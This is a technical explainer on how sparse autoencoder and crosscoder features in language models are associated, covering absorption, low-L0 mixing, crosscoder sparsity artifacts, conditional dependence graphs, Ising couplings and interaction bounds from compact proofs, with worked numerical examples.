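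Take three features with decoder vectors $d_A$ = (1, 0), $d_B$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $d_C$ = (0, 1), and the input (2, 0.5):

| Step | Remainder | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | A, at strength 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C, at strength 0.5 |

The two selected features rebuild the input exactly. A TopK encoder with $k$ = 2 that used the decoder vectors as its weights would instead select A and B, and would reconstruct the input as (3.52, 1.14). A trained encoder would have better weights, so the example exaggerates the difference. But it shows why matching pursuit can tolerate closely aligned features. Once it has selected A, little of the input remains for B to explain.

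The paper used the Babel function to measure overlap between decoder vectors in both kinds of SAE, trained on vision and vision-language models. Over the whole dictionary, the matching-pursuit SAE's vectors overlapped more than those of the ordinary SAEs, which were well spread out. Among features active on the same input, the matching-pursuit SAE's vectors overlapped less. A high cosine between two features in a matching-pursuit dictionary is therefore often a sign that they are alternatives.

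After each step of matching pursuit, the remainder is at right angles to the feature just subtracted, but it can still overlap with features subtracted earlier. The paper reports that this overlap was usually small.

The paper also measured how varied the combinations of active features were. It scaled the eigenvalues of the co-activation matrix to sum to 1 and computed their effective rank, which is the exponential of their entropy. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. As the number of active features per input increased, the effective rank kept growing for the matching-pursuit SAE but soon levelled off for the others. The paper interprets this growth as the discovery of new structure. But strong activations have more weight in this matrix, so a few strong or dense features can keep the effective rank low even if the weaker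 ones combine in many ways.

### Absorption separates a parent from its child

The two scores conflict more sharply when concepts form a hierarchy, in which a parent concept is present whenever its child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short" because every token "short" starts with S. The two concepts may well have orthogonal directions. A dictionary with one feature for each would then contain a pair with zero alignment, even though the child never fires without the parent.

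SAEs often don't learn that dictionary, because it uses two active features on the token "short" where one would do. A single feature can stand for "short" and "starts with S" together, and the general feature can stay silent on that token. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and reproduced it with synthetic data. They gave an SAE four concepts at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions, one present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one of the rarer concepts so that it occurred only together with the common one, and three things happened:

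1. The child's decoder vector became the sum of the parent's direction and its own.
2. The parent's encoder learned to stay silent whenever the child was present.
3. The parent's decoder vector and the two unrelated features did not change.

The reconstruction was still perfect, but cheaper. With decoder vectors of length 1, separate features for parent and child would both fire at strength 1 on a child's input, for an L1 penalty of 2. The combined feature fires alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of 1.41. The scores for the pair follow from the firing rates and the directions:

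| Score | One feature per concept | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.71 |
| P(parent fires given child) | 1 | 0 |
| Lift | 4 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.40 | −0.11 |

Both columns describe the same data. The parent and child features are unaligned and strongly associated in the first dictionary, but aligned and never active together in the second. A search for associated pairs would find them only in the first.

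Chanin and colleagues traced a real case in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One feature at layer 3 appeared to detect tokens starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Ablating this second feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. They then removed the component along a "starts with S" probe direction from the second feature's decoder vector. Ablating the remainder had no significant effect, so the removed component carried the information about the letter.

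This link would have been hard to find from cosines alone. The decoder vector of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for the main S feature, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along the probe direction. This shared direction adds only about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07 to the cosine between the two features. If the directions in a dictionary of this size were random, tens of thousands of pairs would exceed that value. The synthetic case, with its cosine of 0.71, therefore makes absorption look much easier to detect than it was here.

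Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. So low co-activation between a general feature and a specific one is poor evidence that their concepts are unrelated.

Absorption is also an example of a mathematical problem with recovering concepts from activations. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write a table of activations $X$ as

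$$X = HV$$

where the rows of $V$ are the concepts' directions and each row of $H$ lists the strengths of the few concepts present on one token, none of them negative. In general, more than one pair of $H$ and $V$ gives the same $X$. If a child with direction $v_1$ never occurs without its parent $v_0$, the directions $\{v_0, v_1\}$ and $\{v_0, v_0 + v_1\}$ both fit the data exactly, and the second pair needs fewer nonzero strengths. Any guarantee that an SAE finds the original concepts must therefore restrict how they occur together, or provide some other reason to prefer one solution.

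Chen and colleagues prove such a guarantee only for data that follow their synthetic model, under stated conditions. Their training method adjusts each feature's bias to control how often the feature fires, and they also applied a practical version to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Experiments would have to establish whether a real network's activations meet the proof's conditions.

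### Too few active features mix correlated concepts

Absorption requires one concept to imply another, but much weaker correlations can also change the decoder vectors if the dictionary allows too few active features per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed this with five synthetic concepts at right angles, each present in 40 percent of inputs, so two were present on average. Concept 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions.

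Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained a second SAE with an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct directions, but training moved its features away from those directions. The features for concepts 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of concept 0 but no component of one another. When they made the correlations negative, the same features gained a negative component of concept 0.

A simplified case explains the sign. Suppose that all concepts have strength 1, that feature $i$ fires whenever concept $i$ is present, and that concept 0 has no active feature of its own. The reconstruction can then account for concept 0 only through the bias and through a component $a$ in the decoder vector of feature $i$. The squared error is smallest at

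$$a = P(0 \mid i) - P(0 \mid \text{not } i)$$

Suppose each concept is present in 40 percent of inputs. If concept 0 is present in 60 percent of the inputs with concept $i$, it is present in about 27 percent of the others, and $a$ is 0.33. If the first figure is 20 percent instead, the second is about 53 percent, and $a$ is −0.33. Because the two concepts are equally frequent, $a$ also equals their phi coefficient. In this case, the association between the two concepts becomes part of a decoder vector's direction.

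The mixing also aligns features whose concepts are unrelated. Concepts 1 and 2 are independent, but if both their features contain a component $a$ of concept 0, the cosine between the features is $a^2/(1+a^2)$. This is 0.10 when $a$ is either 0.33 or −0.33, so a shared negative component raises the cosine as much as a positive one.

Training mixes the directions because mixing improves reconstruction. In a larger synthetic test with 50 concepts and an average of 11 present, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs limited to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE, with its mixed directions, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct directions. They prove that whenever L0 is too low, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error, so ordinary training will not stay there. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully undo the damage.

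Mixing makes decoder vectors overlap, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors as a warning sign. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which is also around where the features were most useful for classifying text. In a quick survey of public SAEs, L0 values below 100 were very common. For one layer of Gemma, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

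The synthetic concepts in these experiments had orthogonal directions, so any alignment between features had to come from training the dictionary. A language model may place related concepts in similar directions, in which case even a correct dictionary would have aligned features. The average cosine can't distinguish between these two causes of alignment.

Mixing at a low L0 could produce the match that Li and colleagues found between co-activation and cosine similarity, even if the network's own directions were unrelated. Their comparison with shuffled labels doesn't rule that out. Training several SAEs on the same activations with increasing L0 would help test this, because alignment that comes from mixing should shrink as L0 rises.

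A single dominant direction can also make features fire together. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction from several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. For example, features with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both at strength 5, add up to (6, 0). Their cosine is −0.28, yet both must fire to reconstruct (6, 0). One feature along (1, 0) at strength 6 would give the same result, but the TopK objective has no term that would give it a lower loss.

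Such groups arise largely by chance in a particular training run. Each of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined had between 38 and 106 of these features, and at most 2.6 percent of them recurred in a run with a different random seed. The features still ranked among the most important by ablation, because removing one breaks the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation strength for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. They did not count co-activations, but a pair of features from such a group could have a high co-activation score in one dictionary and no counterpart in another.

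### Crosscoders that divide one concept between two models

Crosscoders trained on two models can produce another kind of artificial pair. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders trained on a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it. Researchers had treated a feature as specific to the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model had near-zero length. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can create such "chat-only" features for concepts that both models contain.

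In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty drives the base decoder vector all the way to zero. The concept then ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose that the concept has strength $\alpha$ and the same direction $d$, of length 1, in both models:

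| Dictionary | Base vector | Chat vector | L1 penalty | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | $d$ | $d$ | $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$ | 1 |
| Base-only feature | $d$ | 0 | $\alpha$ | 1 |
| Chat-only feature | 0 | $d$ | $\alpha$ | 1 |

The base-only and chat-only features together have a total L1 penalty of $2\alpha$, the same as the shared feature, and they reconstruct both models' activations equally well. The L1 loss therefore does not favor the shared feature. BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active features and the split version uses two instead of one.

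The two features in the divided pair fire on exactly the same tokens, so their Jaccard similarity and phi are both 1. Within either model, one of their decoder vectors is zero, so the cosine is undefined. The cosine of the stacked vectors is 0. The cosine is 1 only between the base vector of one feature and the chat vector of the other. The features can't interact inside either model, because each model receives a contribution from only one of them.

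Real concepts may be active on somewhat different tokens in the two models. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on another 20. The ideal dictionary has three features that never fire together. The divided dictionary has two, one per model, which fire together on 100 of the 140 tokens, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.71. Training therefore creates a strong association where the ideal dictionary has none, which is the opposite of what absorption does.

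To test whether a chat-only feature $j$ is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues looked for the multiple $\beta$ of its chat contribution that best fits the base activations $h^{base}$:

$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

They computed the same quantity for the chat activations and took the ratio of the base value to the chat value. The ratio is near zero for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. If a concept is present in the chat model at strength 1 on every token where the feature fires, and in the base model at strength 0.8 on 90 percent of those tokens, the ratio is about 0.72. To tell the two artifacts apart, they repeated the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its reconstruction errors. A high ratio for the reconstructions indicates decoupling,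 since other features have captured the concept in the base model, while a high ratio for the errors indicates shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues applied the test to crosscoders with an L0 of about 100 for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, which suggests decoupling. Some chat-only features also had a cosine of 1 with a base-only feature, which is further evidence of decoupling. Most chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

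They also checked the features' causal effect by adding their contributions to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on the result. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model by vector length. Over the first nine response tokens that they scored, adding the more specific half removed 50 percent of the difference from the chat model's own predictions, and adding the other half removed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by the new ratios picked out the features with the larger effect, but ranking by vector length did not. All of these results come from the middle layers of small models.

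BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared features, because it selects features by their combined contribution to both models. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over a model-specific feature that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting features separately for each model. The new crosscoder had more chat-only features, but it also had more decoupling and did not have more features that passed the test.

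## Separating direct from indirect association

Either training or the text can create an association between two features. Features $A$ and $B$ may fire together only because both tend to fire when a third feature, $C$, does. Co-activation counts and decoder cosines use two features at a time, so they can't distinguish this case from a direct link between $A$ and $B$. Partial correlation can distinguish the two cases if $C$ is in the dictionary.

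### Partial correlation

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ each have a correlation of 0.6 with $C$ and 0.36 with each other, and that all three have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction of $A$ from $C$ is then $0.6C$, and so is the best prediction of $B$. Partial correlation is the correlation between what these predictions leave over, $A - 0.6C$ and $B - 0.6C$. The covariance of the two remainders is 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, so $C$ accounts for the whole association. In general,

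$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

If $A$ and $B$ had a correlation of 0.5 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22.

The same calculation applies to the earlier example of two features that fire only in court judgments, independently of each other within them, and have a phi of 0.18 over the whole sample. If the dictionary also has a feature that fires on exactly the tokens from judgments, its phi with each of the two is 0.43. The square of 0.43 is 0.18, the same as the phi between the two features, so their partial correlation controlling for the judgment feature is zero.

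To account for all other features at once, one inverts the covariance matrix. The result, $\Omega$, is called the precision matrix:

$$r_{ij\cdot \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}$$

With the correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36, the entry of $\Omega$ for $A$ and $B$ is 0, and the entry for $A$ and $C$ is −0.94. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in $\Omega$ means that the two variables are independent given all the rest. Feature activations don't follow one, because they are never negative and are zero on most tokens, so a zero means only that no linear association remains between the two features after accounting for the rest. *SimPol* (2026) uses partial correlations to build a network of 20 political beliefs, because two beliefs can be correlated only through a third.

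Conditioning can also hide a real link. Suppose $A$ and $C$ are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with $B$. The partial correlation between $A$ and $B$ given $C$ is only 0.12, as is the one between $C$ and $B$ given $A$. This can happen in sparse dictionaries because feature splitting can produce many near-duplicate features.

### A graph over a whole dictionary

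For a dictionary of 131,072 features, inverting the covariance matrix spreads the noise from rarely active features into the other entries. A cheaper approach is neighbourhood selection, which *Enhancing comorbidity network inference with risk-enriched health trajectories embedding* (2026) applies to diseases. It predicts each variable from the others with a lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. For feature $i$, with activations centred on zero, the regression minimises

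$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_t \Big(f_i(t) - \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ij} f_j(t)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j\neq i} |\beta_{ij}|$$

Without the penalty, $\beta_{ij}$ equals $-\Omega_{ij}/\Omega_{ii}$, so it is zero exactly when the partial correlation is zero. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets small ones to zero. For example, predicting $A$ from $B$ and $C$ with $\lambda$ = 0.1 gives $C$ a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.6. After subtracting $0.5C$, the remainder of $A$ has a covariance of 0.06 with $B$. This is less than $\lambda$, so $B$ gets a coefficient of zero.

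*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, builds graphs over SAE features this way. Each feature is a node, and an edge joins two features that remain associated after the regression accounts for the others. The method has three steps:

1. **Screening.** For each feature, it selects candidate neighbours by their support, which is the set of tokens on which a feature fires. This reduces the number of predictors in each regression.
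2. **Regression.** It runs one lasso regression per feature on those candidates.
3. **Calibration.** It repeats the procedure on resampled data and compares the edges with those expected by chance.

An earlier post by the author, *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs*, describes a first version in more detail. It screened by correlation instead of support, and kept an edge only if the regressions for both features selected it. The author ran it 30 times on random samples of text. Each run had a control in which the author shuffled every feature's activations separately, which preserves how often and how strongly a feature fires but breaks its links to the others. The largest test used an SAE with about 131,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, on text from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages:

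| Edge appears in at least | Edges in real data | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 runs | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 runs | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 runs | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 30 runs | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Almost all the edges in a single run could be noise, so the method relies heavily on resampling to identify real ones. The control is also important because chance edges are not spread evenly over the dictionary's 8.6 billion pairs. If they were, only about two would appear in more than one run, but 1,981 did in the controls. A formula that assumed an even spread would therefore make recurring edges look far more significant than they are.

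The author examined only the 302 edges that appeared in every run. They joined 227 features, or about 0.2 percent of the dictionary, and 98 of these formed one large connected group. Several small separate groups had clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", "has been", and negations. The large group was less coherent, and some of its parts mixed technical jargon, legal language and code. The author points out that stability across samples of the same text doesn't show that the features or the edges correspond to anything in the model's computation.

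*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applied the later version to Gemma Scope SAEs on FineWeb and on WMDP-bio, biological text linked to a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. It reports that the graphs were sparse, stable under resampling and modular, with many edges within groups of features and few between them. Many neighbourhoods linked features with related meanings. Neither decoder cosine similarity nor raw activation correlation explained the graphs well.

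In the earlier post, edge strength was only weakly correlated with cosine similarity, but many of the smallest groups seemed to consist of duplicated features with high cosines, and the author left those groups out of the interpretation. A graph can therefore contain many aligned pairs even if cosine similarity is a poor predictor of its edges overall. Correlation still mattered in the earlier version because only strongly correlated pairs reached the regression, but it didn't predict which of those pairs survived.

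### Couplings between features that are on or off

Screening by shared support discards pairs that avoid each other, such as features for "Monday" and "Tuesday", although these clearly belong to one concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a model that can represent both joint firing and mutual exclusion. The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, reduces each feature to a switch $s_i$, which is +1 when the feature fires and −1 when it doesn't. The probability of a pattern of switches is

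$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ for its direct association with feature $j$. The model implies that

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ fires} \mid \text{rest})}{P(i \text{ silent} \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

When feature $j$ starts to fire, $s_j$ rises by 2, and the log-odds that $i$ fires change by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.25 therefore multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. If the coupling is zero, the two features are independent given the others.

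For a model with only two features, the coupling follows from the table of counts:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}$$

The two features that each fire on 200 of 10,000 tokens, and together on 100, have an Ising coupling of 1.14. In a second pair, each feature fires on 200,000 of ten million tokens, but they fire together on only 40, where chance would give 4,000. Their coupling is −1.16, about as strong as the first pair's. Phi is 0.49 for the first pair but only −0.02 for the second, so the second pair's exclusion is much easier to see in the Ising coupling than in phi.

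Computing the exact probabilities would require summing over all $2^m$ possible patterns of $m$ features. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each feature's probability given all the others. This amounts to fitting one logistic regression per feature, with the two estimates for each pair constrained to be equal. A penalty keeps the number of couplings small, as in the lasso.

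They use the couplings to find concepts that take a range of values, such as temperature or the day of the week. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, these concepts form curves or surfaces in a few dimensions, which the paper calls manifolds. The signs of the couplings depend on how a dictionary divides a manifold. Consider a quarter circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees:

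- Two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild every point. Both fire almost everywhere on the curve and neither fires when the concept is absent, so their coupling is positive. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture.
- Nine features could instead cover ten degrees each. At most one fires at a time, so their couplings are negative. The paper calls this shattering.
- With many broad, overlapping features, neighbours fire together while distant ones exclude each other. The couplings are then mixed, which the paper calls dilution.

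To find a manifold without knowing its features in advance, the method searches for communities, groups of features that are strongly coupled to one another. It uses the absolute values of the couplings because either sign can indicate that two features belong to the same concept. It then checks whether the activations within each group vary mainly along a few dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on synthetic 128-dimensional data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Each input combined four shapes. When a TopK SAE kept about 8 to 16 features active, the coupling matrix had clear blocks that matched the shapes. Features represented several shapes at once when fewer were active, and the blocks broke into fragments when more were.

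A test in Llama 3.1 8B compared five ways of grouping nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation rates separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. The test is small, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, because a simple conditional rate did about as well.

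The search over a whole BatchTopK dictionary of 32,768 features recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one that nobody had labelled beforehand, for measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. These examples are promising, but they don't show how many of the communities are meaningless. Bhalla and colleagues describe such recovery as possible but unreliable. The SAEs they trained on Llama mostly showed dilution, where communities are hardest to identify.

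### The negative covariance that a fixed k forces

Some negative associations come from the activation rule. Because a TopK dictionary keeps L0 constant, the covariances between its features add up to a negative number. The same is true for each feature separately. Let $b_i$ again be 1 when feature $i$ fires and 0 otherwise. The sum of all the $b_j$ is always $k$, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so for every feature $i$,

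$$0 = \text{Cov}\Big(b_i, \sum_j b_j\Big) = p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(b_i, b_j)$$

so the covariances of $i$ with all the other features add up to $-p_i(1-p_i)$. Their average is negative for every feature that sometimes fires and sometimes doesn't. With four features, $k$ = 2 and all six possible pairs equally likely, any two features fire together a sixth of the time instead of the quarter that independence would give. Their correlation is −1/3. With $m$ features and the same symmetry, it is $-1/(m-1)$.

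In a dictionary of 20,480 features, that is only −0.00005. Levinson found a median phi of about −0.0005 in a dictionary of this size, which is ten times as large, so this effect, spread evenly across pairs, can't explain it. A few strongly associated pairs among many that almost never fire together would produce a negative median even without a limit on L0.

Conditioning on the other features makes the effect much larger. If exactly $k - 1$ of the other features fire, then exactly one of $A$ and $B$ must fire. Given all the other features, $A$ and $B$ are therefore perfectly exclusive whenever their states aren't already fixed, even if their ordinary correlation is almost zero. The covariance matrix of the $b_i$ also has no inverse, because each $b_i$ equals $k$ minus the sum of the others. Using this identity to predict one feature requires a coefficient of −1 on every other feature, which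 a penalised regression largely avoids. The identity doesn't apply to regressions on activation strengths, because the sum of the strengths can vary.

The TopK constraint also violates a condition of the theorem that connects zero couplings with conditional independence. Bhalla and colleagues state that the theorem requires every on-off pattern to have positive probability, but under TopK every pattern with more or fewer than $k$ active features has probability zero, so the couplings fitted to a TopK dictionary are an approximation.

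Under BatchTopK, L0 varies between tokens. By the earlier formula for the variance of L0, the average covariance is negative only if L0 varies less than it would with independent features. If features fired independently at low rates, with an average L0 of 64, the standard deviation of L0 would be about 8. Bussmann and colleagues observed a range from one active feature to more than 80, which suggests a wider spread than independence would produce, and so a positive average covariance. Features still compete for places in the batch total, but an extra active feature on one token can displace a feature on any other token in the batch. The fixed threshold used after training removes the limit on the batch total, but the effects of training on the decoder vectors and the encoder remain.

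Variation in L0 can also inflate the measured association between features. Suppose that half of all tokens activate 20 features and half activate 100, chosen at random from a large dictionary. The average pair of features has a lift of about 1.43 even though the features are unrelated, because both are more likely to fire on tokens with 100 active features. Shuffling each feature separately removes this variation in L0, so an edge that exceeds the shuffled control may still be due to it. A better control would preserve both the number of active features on each token and each feature's firing rate.

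### Hidden causes, different texts and causal links

Partial correlation controls only for the variables included in the analysis. If the dictionary has no feature for $C$, the correlation of 0.36 between $A$ and $B$ remains and looks direct. The omitted common cause may be a topic, a property that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or a feature in another layer. Absorption creates a similar problem even when the dictionary has a feature for the common cause, because a general feature that doesn't activate on a specific token can't account for the associations there.

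A hidden cause does leave a recognisable pattern if it affects many features. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) writes the precision matrix of the observed variables as a sparse matrix of direct links minus a low-rank matrix from hidden causes. For $A$ and $B$ with $C$ hidden,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.15 & -0.41 \\ -0.41 & 1.15 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.56 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.56 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.41 & 0.41 \\ 0.41 & 0.41 \end{pmatrix}$$

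The zeros mean there is no direct link, and the last matrix contains the whole effect of $C$. Two features alone don't provide enough information to find this split. It may be possible with hundreds of features that share a few hidden causes. Neither the Ising model nor the lasso procedure in the earlier post includes a term for hidden causes.

The edges also depend on the mix of texts, as the association between the two court-judgment features did. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* found some organisation common to its FineWeb and WMDP-bio graphs and some specific to each. An edge that appears in both graphs is less likely to come from the makeup of one corpus, although the same hidden cause can produce it in both.

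A conditional dependence isn't a causal link. An ordinary SAE computes all its features at once, so none causes another on the same token. An edge between two features must come from earlier computation, from overlap between their encoder vectors, or from the text. Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving Llama's activations along a manifold changed its predictions smoothly, for example from cold to warm words. This is causal evidence about the manifold, but they found the directions without the SAE, so it doesn't test whether coupled features act together.

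Conditioning on a third feature can create an association between independent features. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ each fire on 10 percent of tokens, independently of each other, and that $C$ fires exactly when both do. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ is zero, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with $C$. Their partial correlation given $C$ is −0.10, because $A$ and $B$ never fire together on tokens where $C$ does not fire. Similarly, a dictionary with a separate feature for "Starbucks" could produce a negative edge between "star" and "coffee", even though the network combines the two.

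## An interaction score for crosscoder features in MLP layers

A graph of conditional dependences describes how features' activations vary together, but not what the network later computes from them. Finding features that the network combines requires following them into the layer that takes them as input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) does this for MLP layers, using a score that came from an attempt to prove how well a model performs.

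### Proofs that cost less than running the model

Running a model on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy, but there are usually far too many inputs. A compact proof uses some understanding of how the model works to guarantee a minimum accuracy with much less computation. Its quality depends on how much computation it takes to check and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true one.

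Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 very small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The models work by paying the most attention to the largest number and copying it. A proof that uses part of this explanation only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers:

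| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must use the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. The models' weights contain many small, apparently random components that mostly cancel in practice. A short proof can't show that they cancel, so it must add up their largest possible effects. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that these errors grow from one component to the next.

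They also had to devise the proofs by hand for each task. In episode 40 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, Jason Gross described how a crosscoder could make this step almost automatic. The proof would treat the crosscoder as a complete explanation of the model and bound how wrong that explanation is.

### A bound that grows from layer to layer

The proof starts from a stored list of the crosscoder's feature activations on every token. Finding this list takes a lot of compute, but only the compute needed to check the proof counts. Decoding the activations at the last layer gives the model's predicted output, and the loss of this prediction is easy to compute. The remaining step is to bound the distance between the crosscoder's reconstruction $\hat{a}^l$ and the model's real activations $a^l$ at the last layer.

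At the first layer, one can measure this distance directly. For each later layer, let $T^l$ be the function that the layer applies to its input, and let $K^l$ be the most that this function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Then

$$\lVert a^l - \hat{a}^l \rVert \;\le\; K^l\, \lVert a^{l-1} - \hat{a}^{l-1} \rVert + \lVert T^l(\hat{a}^{l-1}) - \hat{a}^l \rVert$$

The first term is the error from the previous layer, amplified by the current one. The second is the new error added because the current layer doesn't map one reconstruction exactly to the next. If every layer can double distances and adds a new error of 0.05, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 0.25, 0.55, 1.15 and 2.35 over four layers. The bounds become useless in the same way for the real models in the paper. The paper reports a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for any whole model, and describes the full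 proof only as possible in principle.

Computing the new error separately for every token would mean running the model on the whole dataset, which the proof is supposed to avoid. The paper therefore approximates the layer's output by a sum of functions $g_v$, each of which depends only on the activation $f_v$ of one feature:

$$\lVert T^l(\hat{a}^{l-1}) - \hat{a}^l \rVert \;\le\; \Big\lVert T^l(\hat{a}^{l-1}) - \sum_v g_v(f_v) \Big\rVert + \Big\lVert \sum_v g_v(f_v) - \hat{a}^l \Big\rVert$$

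The last term involves only functions of a single number, so one can tabulate them in advance. The middle term, which the paper calls the interaction error, is the error from treating the features one at a time.

The choice of $g_v$ determines what this error measures. For each neuron and token, the paper keeps only the dominant feature, the one with the largest absolute contribution to the neuron's input, and counts all the others as error. If $g_v$ were instead the layer's response to feature $v$ alone, the error would be zero whenever the features' effects add.

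Gross explained the choice of pairs in the AXRP interview. A proof that treated each feature separately couldn't establish which feature is strongest at a neuron. With 100 active features, it would have to add 99 error terms to each feature, all at their maximum size. A proof that treats features in pairs can compare every feature with the dominant one. This takes roughly one run of the model per pair, or about 2.4 million runs for a crosscoder with 1,536 features, regardless of the size of the dataset. Gross regards pairs as a sensible default. If three features turn out to matter at some neuron, a longer proof can treat triples there.

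### The score for a pair of features

Suppose that neuron $k$ has input weights $w_k$, bias $b$ and output vector $o_k$. Feature $v$ contributes

$$c_v = f_v\,(w_k \cdot d_v)$$

to the neuron's input, where $d_v$ is its decoder vector at the point that the layer reads from. Let $i$ be the dominant feature. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so leaving out all the other features causes an error of at most

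$$\Big|\text{ReLU}\Big(c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j + b\Big) - \text{ReLU}(c_i + b)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq i} |c_j|$$

If a neuron has contributions of 2, 1 and −0.5 and no bias, its true output is 2.5, and its output with the dominant feature alone is 2. The actual error is therefore 0.5, but the bound is 1.5 because it doesn't account for the partial cancellation between the two smaller contributions.

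Each term of the sum belongs to one non-dominant feature $j$. The neuron multiplies its output by $o_k$ before adding it to the residual stream, so the paper multiplies the term by the length of $o_k$. It then divides by a normaliser $N^l$, the average length of the residual stream after the layer divided by its number of dimensions, to make layers comparable:

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\lVert o_k \rVert}{N^l}\, |c_j|$$

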